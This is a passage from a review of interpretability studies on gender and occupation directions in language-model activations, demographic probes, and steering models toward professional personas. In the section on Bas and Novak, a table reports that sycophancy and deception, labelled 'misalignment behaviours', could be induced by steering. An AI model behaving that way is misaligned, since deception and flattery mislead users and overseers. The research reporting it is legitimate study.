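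Other methods improve the trade-off. SPLINCE removes linear information about gender while preserving the correlation between the activations and the profession. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) reports that deleting only two directions kept most of the accuracy on professions and narrowed the gender gap. Still, if erasing gender changes how a model answers as a nurse, the change may come from lost information about nursing. Experimenters have to rule this out before concluding that the model's nurse persona depends on gender.

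### First names, occupations and a gender direction

Occupation and gender also influence each other inside newer models. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, studied versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. To find a gender direction in these models, they adapted a method developed for word embeddings, using nine word pairs such as "she" and "he" and averaging each word's activations over 6,000 Wikipedia contexts.

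They checked the direction by using it to classify 470 first names as mostly female or mostly male. In Llama, a name's position along the direction gave 75.2% accuracy, about the same as using the whole activation (75.5%), while a random direction gave 47.1%. In Mistral, the direction captured less of the relevant information, giving 67.8% accuracy against 74.0% for the whole activation.

An and colleagues then wrote prompts that gave a person's name and job, asked whether the person was male or female, and began the answer by repeating the name. These models process text from left to right, so the job can affect the activation of the repeated name but not of the first. Female-dominated jobs such as nursing moved the repeated name's activation towards the female end, and male-dominated jobs such as comedy moved it towards the male end. The probability that the model would answer "female"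 shifted in the same direction. The question about gender could also have moved the names, so they used the neutral word "person" as a baseline. Ambiguous names moved most, and strongly gendered names mostly kept their gender, except in OLMo.

Names also affected the jobs models predicted. An and colleagues took 270 *Bias in Bios* biographies for each of the 28 occupations, with names and pronouns removed, and inserted each of the 470 names into each one in turn. One dietitian's biography mentioned "becoming a new mom". Llama classified its subject as a personal trainer when the name was Duc, Hunter or Dakota, and as a dietitian when it was Ivory, Laquinta or Bonnie.

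If the gender direction explained this behaviour, developers could perhaps look for bias in the activations. An and colleagues tested the idea with two correlations for each occupation:

- The bias coefficient measures whether the model recognises the occupation more often when the name is more feminine. In Llama it was −0.55 for pastors and 0.68 for dietitians.
- The internal coefficient measures whether names further towards the female end of the gender direction make the correct occupation more probable.

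Across occupations, the two coefficients correlated at 0.61 in Llama, 0.76 in Mistral, 0.86 in OLMo and 0.90 in Phi. But the internal coefficient missed some biased behaviour, for example towards nurses and journalists, and gave false alarms for physicians and accountants. These errors could mislead anyone checking a particular occupation, even if the coefficient ranks occupations fairly well overall.

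These errors are more serious than they may seem, because the internal coefficient includes an output, the probability that the model assigns to the correct occupation. That probability largely determines whether the model recognises the occupation, so the two coefficients should agree to some extent whatever the gender direction does. An and colleagues also did not alter activations along the gender direction, so their experiment shows that names affect predictions, but not that they do so through that direction. Names also differ in frequency, associated ethnicity and how the model splits them into tokens, and any of these could contribute.

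### What a model infers about its user

A probe for user attributes may only be picking up the wording of the conversations. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, made this explanation less likely by training and testing their probes on different kinds of text. The probes covered age, gender, race and socioeconomic status, but not occupation. The researchers trained them on introductions in which the user either stated the attribute or gave no information about it, then tested them on conversations about stereotyped foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, such as one in which the user often eats miso soup. Word counts learned from the introductions would have been of little use in classifying these conversations.

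In Gemma 2 9B, the probe for race predicted "Asian" in 7.4% of conversations without stereotypes and in 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian content. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable, because Gemma's probe became more erratic during neutral conversations and both models' age probes shifted towards predicting "child". Neplenbroek and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to complete a sentence about the user with each group's name, and these probabilities shifted with the stereotypes too.

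Both measurements relied on inserting words such as "I think the race of this user is" into the conversation. The insertion may lead a model to infer an attribute that it would not otherwise have inferred, so evidence from ordinary answers matters too. When the user asked directly "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers, but inferences about race still affected answers to indirect requests. For example, after a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a story about a festival from the user's culture and filled it with Korean street food and K-pop.

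Users could reduce such inferences by stating their group at the start, but they could not always prevent them. When later topics were stereotypically associated with another gender, the probe showed Llama assigning users the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct this by steering with the probe's own weights. When they steered towards the group that the user had stated, that group became the most likely completion in more than 77% of conversations, and the models mentioned it more often in their answers. At high steering strengths, however, the answers consisted only of the group's name. Although the probe could recognise when users had given no information about their group, steering towards "no information" generally did not remove the models' inferences about these users, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering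 indirect questions.

### An expertise vector and the claim of hidden bias

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied how expert the model takes its user to be, a property closer to profession. They claim that gender, race and socioeconomic status influence this representation even where the model's behaviour looks unbiased.

They built an expertise vector by taking the difference in mean activations between sentences from experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and sentences from novices, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". None of the sentences named a profession. A new prompt's expertise score is the position of its last token's activation along this vector, calculated like the nurse score in the earlier two-number example.

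GPT-5 wrote 100 questions for each of 20 common professions, 25 for each of four levels of experience. The instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B answered them. Fuentes and Mueller sampled five answers for each question and each description of the user, or 10,000 per demographic group. They measured each answer's reading level by averaging two readability formulas. One is based on word and sentence length, and the other on sentence length and the share of words unfamiliar to fourth-grade children.

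Adding the expertise vector at a middle layer made Gemma-2-9B's and Llama-3-8B's answers harder to read, and subtracting it made them easier. The size of the effect varied by occupation. The vector therefore influences behaviour, though reading level is an indirect measure of the user expertise the model infers.

Fuentes and Mueller next tested whether the score responds to a stated job. After each question, the user gave either the relevant profession or one from an unrelated field. For nearly all professions, the relevant job produced a higher expertise score. A measure of expertise should give this result, but so would a vector that only detected a match between the question's topic and the job.

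#### Demographic prompts with and without an occupation

In the main experiment, users stated their demographic group, either alone ("I'm a woman") or with the relevant job ("I'm a woman, and I'm a developer"). Fuentes and Mueller treat education and adulthood as legitimate evidence of expertise, and gender, race and socioeconomic status as irrelevant. Adults scored higher than children in every model, and college graduates scored higher than people who had not attended college in every model except Gemma-2-2B.

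The irrelevant attributes gave less consistent results. Gemma-2-2B assigned higher expertise scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B assigned high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. According to the main text, adding an occupation reduced such differences. But according to the caption of the accompanying figure, this held only for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and an occupation often had the opposite effect in Gemma-2-9B. Reading levels differed by socioeconomic status but little by race or gender.

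#### Hiring decisions under steering

Fuentes and Mueller then asked the models whether to hire candidates for an IT job. They used 111 résumés, each with names signalling a Black or White man or woman, and steered at the last token of the prompt. They built a second vector for this task from pairs of prompts in which the résumé either suited the job or came from another field. The table shows the percentage of candidates hired.

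| Vector | Steering | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General expertise | Positive | 74.6 | 78.4 | 98.9 |
| General expertise | None | 49.6 | 78.4 | 95.3 |
| General expertise | Negative | 24.8 | 52.7 | 41.2 |
| Hiring-specific | Positive | 50.7 | 81.1 | 100.0 |
| Hiring-specific | None | 48.9 | 78.2 | 95.3 |
| Hiring-specific | Negative | 39.4 | 71.4 | 2.7 |

The clearest result is for the general vector in Gemma-2-2B, which raised or lowered the hiring rate by about 25 points depending on its sign. In Gemma-2-9B, only negative steering had an effect. Llama already hired 95.3% of candidates, so its hiring rate had little room to rise. When only negative steering works, it is harder to rule out that the vector disrupts the model in general, and Fuentes and Mueller do not compare their vectors with random ones of equal size.

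The hiring-specific vector had a further advantage because Fuentes and Mueller chose its layer and token position by how much it favoured "Yes" over "No" on 20 prompts from the IT résumé dataset. Its effect on hiring is therefore partly a result of this selection.

Fuentes and Mueller also found these effects with vectors for other work-related qualities, most of which pointed in similar directions. In Llama, adding a vector for collaboration raised the hiring rate from 95.3% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 85.4%.

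Steering can also change Llama's hiring decisions through expertise, an attribute the model does not appear to rely on normally. Subtracting the expertise vector cut its hiring rate by more than half. But without steering, the candidates Llama rejected had slightly higher expertise scores on average than those it accepted (0.17 against 0.16). Fuentes and Mueller conclude that Llama relies more on other attributes, such as adaptability and teamwork.

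#### What the significance statements support

The claim of hidden bias requires expertise scores to differ between groups while behaviour does not. The main text reports this pattern for the hiring task, but the appendix reports no significant differences by race or gender in either hiring rates or expertise scores. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the average score on the general vector ranged only from 34.91 for White women to 35.07 for White men.

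The evidence for unbiased hiring is also weak. Gemma-2-2B hired 46.9% of candidates with Black women's names and 50.5% of those with Black men's names, but each rate has a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points, so the test could easily miss a real gap of several points. Since the résumés were otherwise identical, comparing decisions on the same résumé under different names would be more sensitive.

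For the professional questions, the main text again says that expertise scores change with race and gender. But in the caption of the figure showing both expertise scores and reading levels, Fuentes and Mueller write that they "do not observe significant differences between gender and race demographics". This may refer only to reading levels, which would remove the contradiction, but the caption doesn't specify. The appendix reports significant differences for particular occupations, and these vary widely by profession and model. With 20 professions, three models and several attributes, some differences would reach significance by chance unless the analysis corrected for the number of comparisons.

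Socioeconomic status is the clearest demographic difference in the study, but it also appears in the reading levels, so it is not hidden. It also fits poorly with the proposed mechanism. Gemma-2-9B gave low-income users high expertise scores, and steering towards expertise made its answers more complex, so low-income users should have received more complex answers. But in the instruction-tuned models, higher-income users received the more complex answers in most professions.

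## Injecting an occupation into a model

Maps and probes do not show whether a vector for one occupation can make a model answer as a member of that occupation. Three studies have tried to steer models this way. Two measured success by counting correct answers to test questions, and only the third checked whether the answers sounded like someone in that role.

### Twenty-nine roles and a multiple-choice exam

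*Can Role Vectors Affect LLM Behaviour?* (Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio, 2025) describes vectors built for 29 roles in seven open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the roles are occupations, such as nurse, lawyer and statistician, but they also include "enthusiast" and "partisan". The researchers started from short descriptions of people, such as a pharmaceutical chemist who analyses medical devices. For each role, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 128 requests that such people would be likely to make. The role's vector is the difference in mean activations between these requests and 128 general ones, measured after the model has read the request and before it starts to answer.

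The models therefore received questions that a chemist might ask, with no instruction to be a chemist. The vector could represent chemistry as a topic, or a user who is a chemist, at least as well as it represents the model playing a chemist.

Each role had many candidate vectors, one for every combination of layer and token position. Potertì and colleagues chose among them using 2,457 questions in eight fields from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They used 70% of the questions for selection and 30% for testing. A candidate qualified if adding it at full strength (α = 1) raised the model's score in the role's own field and deleting its direction from every layer did not raise it. For each role, they used the qualifying candidate with the largest gain.

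The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B. Changes are relative to the baseline, so +10% on a baseline of 50% means 55%.

| Field | Baseline | Best role from the field | Best role from outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 67% | economic researcher, +5.7% | nurse, +5.4% |
| Computing and electrical engineering | 66% | software engineer, +1.2% | economist, +0.6% |
| Law | 69% | bailiff, +2.2% | biologist, +2.2% |
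| Mathematics | 29% | mathematician, +9.5% | nurse, +16.7% |
| Medicine | 70% | surgeon, +4.7% | physicist, +5.9% |
| Natural science | 53% | biologist, +11.2% | economic researcher, +9.0% |
| Politics | 93% | partisan, +1.1% | economist, +1.1% |
| Psychology | 80% | psychologist, +3.1% | surgeon, +2.5% |

The nurse vector helps more with mathematics than the mathematician vector does, which would be surprising if the vectors supplied professional knowledge. Potertì and colleagues acknowledge these gains across fields and suggest that the vectors may introduce expert-like signals that help with many tasks. Another possible explanation is that many different vectors happen to make the model slightly better at multiple-choice questions.

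Selection and testing may also not have been separate, because the reported scores probably include the questions used to choose the vectors. The law test set has 60 questions, so one more correct answer would raise a baseline of 69% by about 2.4% in relative terms. But the law results include changes of 0.7%, which is the effect of one answer in the full set of 200. The sizes of the changes in the other seven fields match the full sets too. Picking the best of many candidate vectors yields some gain on the questions used to choose them by luck alone. *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio, 2025), an earlier version of the study, used the same questions for both selection and testing.

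MedQA, a separate set of medical exam questions, is a better test because it played no part in the selection. The five medical vectors raised Gemma's accuracy on it from 52% to between 53.6% (nurse) and 55.0% (doctor). Potertì and colleagues tested only medical vectors on MedQA, so the physicist vector might have raised accuracy just as much.

Deleting a role's direction also affected scores outside its field. Without the mathematician direction, Gemma scored 25% lower in mathematics, but also 21% lower in computing and engineering and 20% lower in law. Deleting the politician direction raised Gemma's mathematics score by 46%. These changes may be a poor measure of mathematical ability, because the baseline score in mathematics was 29%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

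#### Asking what the vector means

Potertì and colleagues also tested whether each vector represented the role it was named after. They asked each model "What does ♦ represent?" while adding a vector at three times its usual strength. Llama 3.1 8B, steered with a chemist vector, described the symbol as a small molecule or functional group. Claude 3.5 Haiku then judged whether each answer contained content from the role's domain.

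Among the vectors that improved scores in their own field, 30% passed this test in Gemma 2 9B, about 15% in the two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 6% in Qwen 1.8B. The test may miss some vectors that represent the role, because a concept can affect a model's answers without being easy to name. But it is also lenient, since an answer about molecules passes whether or not the model is acting as a chemist. Most of the vectors that raised scores therefore have no demonstrated connection to their role, and the rest may represent only its subject matter.

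The study concludes that changing activations affects performance more than persona prompts do. Its evidence on prompts comes from earlier work by Zheng and colleagues (2024), who found that adding personas had no effect on accuracy or slightly reduced it. A direct comparison would need to test both methods on the same models and questions.

### A mathematics teacher and a quiz contestant

Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, did make this comparison for two roles. They built their vectors from the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary (here with 65,000 or 131,000 entries). Each direction is a feature, which researchers label by, for example, the words it makes more likely. Steering with such features has had mixed results,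 though *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that better labels make them as effective as a light form of fine-tuning.

For arithmetic, the model played a mathematics teacher and the user a student. For commonsense questions, it played a contestant in a general knowledge quiz. The method has four steps:

1. Run 1,000 questions through the model with and without a role prompt, using five wordings of the prompt, and average each feature's activation over the tokens.
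2. Rank the features by how much more strongly and how much more often they are active with the role prompt.
3. Take the top 15 and add up their directions, weighting each by its average activation with the role prompt. This gives the steering vector s.
4. Add λs to the activation of the last token at a late layer, where λ sets the strength, and shrink the result back to the activation's original length.

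The top features for the teacher include mathematics, tutoring and problem solving, and those for the contestant include quiz, contest and host. These labels seem to match the roles, but they describe the text of the prompt and are weak evidence about how the model represents itself in a role. The averages in the first step cover the tokens of the role prompt, which names a mathematics teacher or a quiz, so a feature for the word "quiz" would rank highly simply because the prompt contains it.

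Wang and colleagues tested three models on the benchmarks GSM8K and SVAMP, which contain arithmetic word problems, and CSQA, which contains commonsense questions with five options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Benchmark | No role | Role prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 40.3 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
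| | SVAMP | 59.8 | 54.6 | 63.7 |
| | CSQA | 31.9 | 27.3 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 18.4 | 24.3 | 22.1 |
| | SVAMP | 31.6 | 55.1 | 34.2 |
| | CSQA | 17.2 | 25.9 | 20.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 39.1 | 49.7 | 39.9 |
| | SVAMP | 37.5 | 75.3 | 45.1 |
| | CSQA | 41.7 | 46.4 | 48.1 |

Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with one and with four worked examples, for 27 comparisons in all. Steering beat the unsteered model in 25 and tied in 2. It beat the role prompt in 17, but most of those wins were small, while the prompt's largest win was 30 points, for Gemma 2 9B on SVAMP. The comparison slightly favours the prompt, because they reported only the best of the prompt's five wordings.

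Some of the gains may come from clearer answers rather than better reasoning. Gemma 2 2B scored 17.2% on CSQA without a role, below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests many of its answers contained no usable choice. The experimenters also cut off answers after 150 tokens. With four worked examples showing the expected format, Llama scored 72.2% on the same benchmark, and steering added only 0.4 points.

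The choice of features did affect accuracy. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 15 top-ranked features with those ranked 6th to 20th, Llama's gain of 7.9 points on CSQA became a loss of 1.2. The top five features evidently help with these questions, but accuracy alone can't show whether they give the model the role of a quiz contestant or make it generally more inclined to select an answer.

### Six occupations and ninety shared questions

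Sampedro Mazon and colleagues measured the role itself. They compared an M&A (mergers-and-acquisitions) lawyer, a corporations law professor, a general professor, an administrative assistant, a cashier and a competitive athlete. The first three make the test harder because they partly overlap. The lawyer shares a field with the law professor, who shares an approach with the general professor.

The questions that all the roles shared numbered 90, of which 15 came from a given role's own field and 75 from the other five. For each question i, the extraction starts from the difference between the role and default activations:

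Δᵢ = h(role, i) − h(default, i)

A judge, the language model gpt-4.1-mini, scored how well each answer expressed the role, from 0 to 3. Only coherent answers with a score s of 2 or 3 counted, in proportion to that score. The researchers averaged separately over the questions inside the role's field and those outside it, then gave the two averages equal weight:

v_in = Σ sᵢΔᵢ / Σ sᵢ, over questions inside the field

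v_out = Σ sᵢΔᵢ / Σ sᵢ, over questions outside the field

v = ½ v_in + ½ v_out

Questions outside the field make up 83% of the set, so they would dominate without the equal weighting. Sharing the questions makes this design much less vulnerable to topic effects than that of Potertì and colleagues. It doesn't remove those effects entirely, since a lawyer may bring up contracts when asked about training for a race.

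#### Stability and angles

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, and higher values make unlikely ones more common. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted every vector 30 times at each temperature. At temperature 1.0, the average cosine similarity between two extractions of the same role was 0.915 to 0.977 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, depending on the role and layer, and 0.907 to 0.954 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Changing the temperature barely altered the average vectors. Random sampling therefore has little influence on the vectors, but these figures don't measure how much they would change with different questions.

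The two law roles were clearly distinct. At temperature 1.0, the angle between the M&A lawyer and the law professor was 48.8 to 53.1 degrees on Qwen, depending on the layer (cosine about 0.60 to 0.66), and 37.1 degrees on Llama (cosine about 0.80). The two professors were slightly further apart, at 54.4 to 58.1 degrees on Qwen and 41.9 on Llama. These angles are all far larger than the variation between repeated extractions.

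To test whether a vector depends on the role's own subject matter, the researchers compared v_in and v_out. On Qwen, their average cosine was 0.79 for the same role and 0.37 for different roles. On Llama, the averages were closer, at 0.77 and 0.55. Matching each v_out to the nearest average v_in identified the right role every time on Qwen. On Llama, it failed for the cashier, with only 10% of matches correct at the worst temperature. After the researchers removed what all six vectors have in common, every cashier match was correct, so the activations did contain the role, but the common part had obscured it.

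### Can the vector replace the prompt?

To test steering, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues added each vector at layers 19 to 21 of Qwen or layer 12 of Llama. An answer counted as a success if it scored 3 out of 3 for the role, scored at least 75 out of 100 for coherence and contained no garbled or repetitive text. Each condition had 540 answers, 90 to questions from the steered role's own field and 450 to other questions.

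The steering strength was the one that worked best on a separate set of questions while keeping answers coherent. For Qwen, this was usually 0.3 times the typical activation size. A role prompt alone changes the activations by about a tenth of their typical size, so steering moved Qwen about three times as far along the role's direction as the prompt would.

The table gives differences in success rate, in percentage points.

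| Model | Temperature | Vector, against no steering | Random vector, against no steering | Vector, against role prompt | Prompt plus vector, against prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.0 | +16.3 | +0.9 | −10.9 | +5.0 |
| Qwen | 0.5 | +19.1 | +0.7 | −8.5 | +6.5 |
| Qwen | 1.0 | +22.8 | +2.4 | −2.6 | +7.8 |
| Qwen | 1.5 | +3.1 | +0.2 | −9.3 | no coherent setting |
| Llama | 0.0 | +7.0 | −0.9 | −20.0 | +7.6 |
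| Llama | 0.5 | +1.1 | −1.9 | −19.4 | +5.7 |
| Llama | 1.0 | +0.2 | −1.1 | −19.4 | no coherent setting |

The best result was on Qwen at temperature 1.0, where success rose from 9.3% to 32.0%. None of the random vectors had an effect distinguishable from zero, so by the standard set earlier, these occupations are steerable on Qwen at temperatures up to 1.0 and on Llama only at temperature 0. Llama's gains at higher temperatures, and Qwen's at 1.5, were too small to distinguish from zero.

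Steering moved the answers toward the intended role specifically. When the judge scored the same answers against all six roles' rubrics, Qwen's success at temperature 1.0 rose by 24.7 points more on the intended role's rubric than on the other five on average. The judge also guessed which of the six roles had produced each answer. It picked the intended role for 36.9% of steered answers and 17.0% of unsteered ones, where chance is 16.7%. On questions outside the role's field, whose topics suggest a different role, the figures were 25.3% and 6.2%.

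#### Where prompting still wins

At temperature 1.0, Qwen's steered and prompted success rates were close overall because most questions came from outside the role's field. On those questions, the vector succeeded in 27.3% of answers and the prompt in 25.6%, a difference too small to be reliable. On questions inside the field, the prompt succeeded in 80.0% of answers and the vector in 55.6%. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the prompt does better there because it spells out how the role reasons about its own field.

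In the guessing test, 24.1% of Llama's prompted answers named the role outright, for example with "As a corporate M&A lawyer", while no steered answer did. This gave prompting an unfair advantage. Excluding these answers reduced the prompt's lead in identification from 29.4 to 11.7 points.

Adding a vector to a prompted model worked better than either method alone wherever the answers stayed coherent, which was at about half the strength used for steering alone or a little more. On Qwen at temperature 1.0, the entire gain came from questions outside the field, where success rose from 25.6% to 34.9%. The share of answers below the coherence threshold also rose, from 3.1% to 9.8%. On Llama at temperature 0, longer answers may explain part of the gain. On questions outside the field, it fell from 10.0 to 1.8 points when the comparison included only pairs in which the steered answer was not longer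 than the other.

All these results depend on one automated judge, which did both the scoring and the guessing. One of the researchers checked 50 pairs of Qwen answers without knowing which condition each came from, and agreed with the judge in 38 of the 49 pairs where the researcher had a preference (77.6%, 95% confidence interval 63% to 88%). Nobody did this check on Llama's answers. A consistent bias toward certain professional mannerisms in the judge could therefore have inflated the gains, although the random-vector control makes it unlikely that the judge simply rewarded any change in style.

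### The part that all six roles share

Each role prompt asks the model to stop answering as its default self, so the six vectors should have something in common. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues averaged them to find this shared direction. If u is the shared direction scaled to length 1, any role vector v can be split into two perpendicular parts:

v = (v · u)u + [v − (v · u)u]

The first part is shared, and the part in brackets is specific to the role. Because they are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of v. The shared part's portion is therefore

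(v · u)² / ‖v‖²

which is the square of the cosine between v and u. It ranged from 36% to 76% on Qwen and from 65% to 84% on Llama. Some overlap is inevitable, because each vector contributes to the average. Six perpendicular vectors of equal length would each have a sixth of their squared length, or 17%, along their average. The measured portions are well above this, so the roles do have something in common.

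Removing the shared part increases the angle between the M&A lawyer and the law professor to between 77.5 and 80.2 degrees on Qwen and 75.5 degrees on Llama. The two law roles are still more alike than a typical pair. The six remainders must add up to zero, which forces them apart. If they had equal lengths, the average cosine between two of them would be −0.2, an angle of about 102 degrees.

It is unclear what the shared part represents. It may correspond to the general shift away from the Assistant in the map of 275 roles, but Sampedro Mazon and colleagues have not compared the two. The shared part correlates only weakly with answer length. On Qwen, it might also partly reflect a difference between the prompts, because the default prompt kept a standard line about the model's identity and the role prompts replaced it.

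#### Why the near-sum is weak evidence for addition

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues then steered Qwen with each part separately at temperature 1.0.

| Vector added | Change in success rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Whole role vector | +22.8 |
| Role-specific part | +16.9 |
| Shared part | +4.4 |
| Random vector | +2.4 |

The role-specific part produced most of the effect, although the shared part was on average about 14% longer when injected. The role-specific part's effect ranged from 3.3 points for one role to 50.0 for another.

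The two parts' gains add up to 21.3 points, close to the 22.8 of the whole vector. This does not show that the vectors' effects add up, because success rates can add up even when the effects within each answer do not. Suppose that in ten of 100 answers the model adopts the role only if both parts are present, and that in ten others either part is enough. Each part alone then raises the success rate by 10 points and the whole vector raises it by 20, although the effects do not add up in any of these 20 answers.

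The measurements are also too imprecise to establish that the sum of the separate gains matches the whole vector's gain. The 95% interval for the whole vector's gain runs from 18.5 to 27.0 points, and the separate gains have their own uncertainty. If part of each gain comes from a general disturbance that a random vector might also cause, the sum counts that disturbance twice.

More fundamentally, both parts come from the same role vector, so adding them just restores it. This cannot test the compositional claim, which is about vectors extracted separately, such as one for a lawyer and one for scepticism.

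### Thirty turns of conversation

A model playing a role in a product has to keep it up for more than one answer, but models tend to drift from their system prompts as a conversation goes on. Steering might help, because the experimenter can add the vector again at every turn. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested this in 18 conversations of 30 turns per condition, with Qwen at temperature 1.0 and Llama at temperature 0. The table gives the average role score, out of 3.

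| Model | Condition | Turns 1–5 | Turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Role prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 |
| Qwen | Vector | 2.42 | 2.32 |
| Qwen | Prompt plus vector | 2.62 | 2.21 |
| Llama | Role prompt | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Llama | Vector | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Llama | Prompt plus vector | 2.44 | 2.24 |

On Qwen, the role weakened in every condition. It did not weaken reliably more slowly with the vector than with the prompt (p = 0.071). With both combined, the role started strongest but weakened faster than with the prompt alone (p = 0.006), and ended at about the same level. Since the experimenters kept adding the vector at full strength, the decline with the vector can't be due to an instruction getting further back in the conversation. The growing conversation may instead push the model in other directions.

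Over the last five turns, Qwen's success rate was 13.3 points higher with the vector than with the prompt (p = 0.044). Sampedro Mazon and colleagues call this only suggestive, because they chose that window after seeing the first results. The lead remained when they excluded turns with answers cut off by the length limit. Those answers had counted as failures and could have explained the lead, since they made up 35.0% of the prompted answers in turns 21 to 30 but only 8.9% of the steered ones.

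Llama's role score declined more slowly with the vector than with the prompt (p = 0.049), probably because it started lower with the vector and could not fall as far. At the first turn, the vector succeeded in 11.1% of conversations and the prompt in 44.4%. With so few conversations and no correction for the number of comparisons, results this close to p = 0.05 are weak evidence of a difference.

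The researchers also tested whether steering leaves a lasting trace. Normally, the model reread its earlier answers without steering before writing the next one. In another condition, it kept the attention data stored while it wrote those answers under steering. Keeping this data made no detectable difference to the rate of decline in either model. The result is compatible with Beckmann and Butlin's experiment with Aura, in which the edited data opposed the persona in the text, whereas here both favoured the same role.

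### Why did Llama barely respond?

Llama's vectors were stable and distinguishable, so its weak response needs another explanation. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tried 103 combinations of layer and strength on Llama to find better settings, but none raised the average role score above that of the unsteered model. On Qwen, 37 of 70 combinations did.

As an easier test than an occupation, the researchers built a vector from answers given under the instruction to always answer in French, and injected it in the same way. At the best strength, 76.7% of Qwen's answers were in clean, coherent French. None of Llama's were at any strength, because the vector changed the language but made the answers incoherent. The fault is therefore not specific to occupations, and the success on Qwen shows that the code for adding vectors works. The researchers changed the pass criterion for this control after seeing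 garbled output from Llama, which makes it slightly less rigorous.

The large shared part of Llama's vectors might be part of the reason. If this part steers as weakly on Llama as on Qwen, much of the injected vector's length does little steering, and raising the strength to compensate makes the output less coherent. But the parts were injected separately only on Qwen, and this would not explain the French vector.

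The way the vectors were built is a more promising explanation. Chen and colleagues steered the same Llama model with trait vectors, which were built from a two-sided contrast between a trait and its opposite. The occupational vectors have only a one-sided contrast with the default character, because a lawyer has no obvious opposite. Chen and colleagues also used a continuous score, which can show small changes that a threshold of 3 out of 3 misses. The threshold can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama's average role score also did not rise in the search over layers and strengths. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues suggest trying a two-sided contrast, lower strengths and other layers, and steering the prompt's tokens as well.

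Until someone runs these tests, it is unclear whether Llama is hard to steer towards an occupation in general or only with this version of steering. Studies of other behaviours have also reached different conclusions about whether well-separated vectors steer better. Both models here have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models could behave like either of them.

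## Which personas and traits can be steered

A weak result for a few roles, such as Llama's for six occupations, could be due to the roles, the model or the method. Studies that apply the same procedure to dozens of targets make the cause easier to identify, because only the target changes.

### Fifty behaviours in one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built each behaviour's vector with Chen and colleagues' procedure of contrasting prompts, using 20 questions, and steered at layer 15. They also tried prompting the model instead of steering it, using "You are" followed by a description of the persona. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer expressed the target, from 0 to 100.

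| Category | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | sycophancy, deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | pirate, vegan advocate, athlete, artist | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Most occupations fall under archetypes, a category in which steering trailed prompting by more than 20 points. For the doctor and Marie Curie, the gap was 40 to 60 points. These individual gaps are less certain than the averages, because one figure caption names Llama 2 70B as the prompted model. Results varied widely in a fifth category, style and format, where steering produced double spacing well but capital letters badly.

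Steering also damaged the answers, so personas such as the pirate and the athlete were not usable despite an archetype score of 67.1. The answers' average relevance to the question was 44.0 out of 100, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models (Llama and a GPT-4 model). Their coherence fell to 49.3, compared with about 88 with prompting.

The order of the categories may depend on the steering strength. In a separate experiment, Bas and Novak varied the strength from 1 to 20. Expression of the target usually rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. At their best strengths, archetypes and style cues scored highest, and personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower, which nearly reverses the order in the table. Only the public figures did worst in both comparisons, so the evidence that they are hard to steer is stronger than that about archetypes.

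### Can steering supply knowledge?

Bas and Novak explain their results by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. Neuroticism is a disposition that changes how a model says things, and a vector can steer the model toward it. Playing Marie Curie requires facts about her life, which a vector cannot add.

The model already learned those facts in training, however, and retrieves them when a prompt names Marie Curie. The vector may fail to do the same because it is added too late. Poonia and Jain concluded that early layers enrich the tokens that name a persona, but a vector added at layer 15 of 32 skips those layers, and the steered prompt contains no name to enrich. If so, the limit would come from how the vector is added, and steering at other layers might retrieve more. Bas and Novak tested only one layer and acknowledge that others might work better for the categories that steered poorly.

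Some results don't fit the explanation well. Steering was worse than prompting at making the model write in capital letters, which requires no biographical knowledge. Steering for hallucination scored more than 60 points above prompting, the most striking success, but the steered answers may have contained false statements only because they were incoherent. Text damaged by steering can also still seem neurotic, but it is unlikely to pass for Albert Einstein's. The judge may therefore have penalised the same damage more in some categories than in others, and it is hard to say by how much without random vectors for comparison.

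The results for the six occupations give some support to the explanation, because Qwen's vectors did much worse than prompts only on questions inside a role's field, where professional knowledge matters more. A more direct test would score manner and factual accuracy separately, or put the relevant facts in the prompt and then add the vector. If steering lacks knowledge, a steered model given Curie's biography should do nearly as well as one told to be her.

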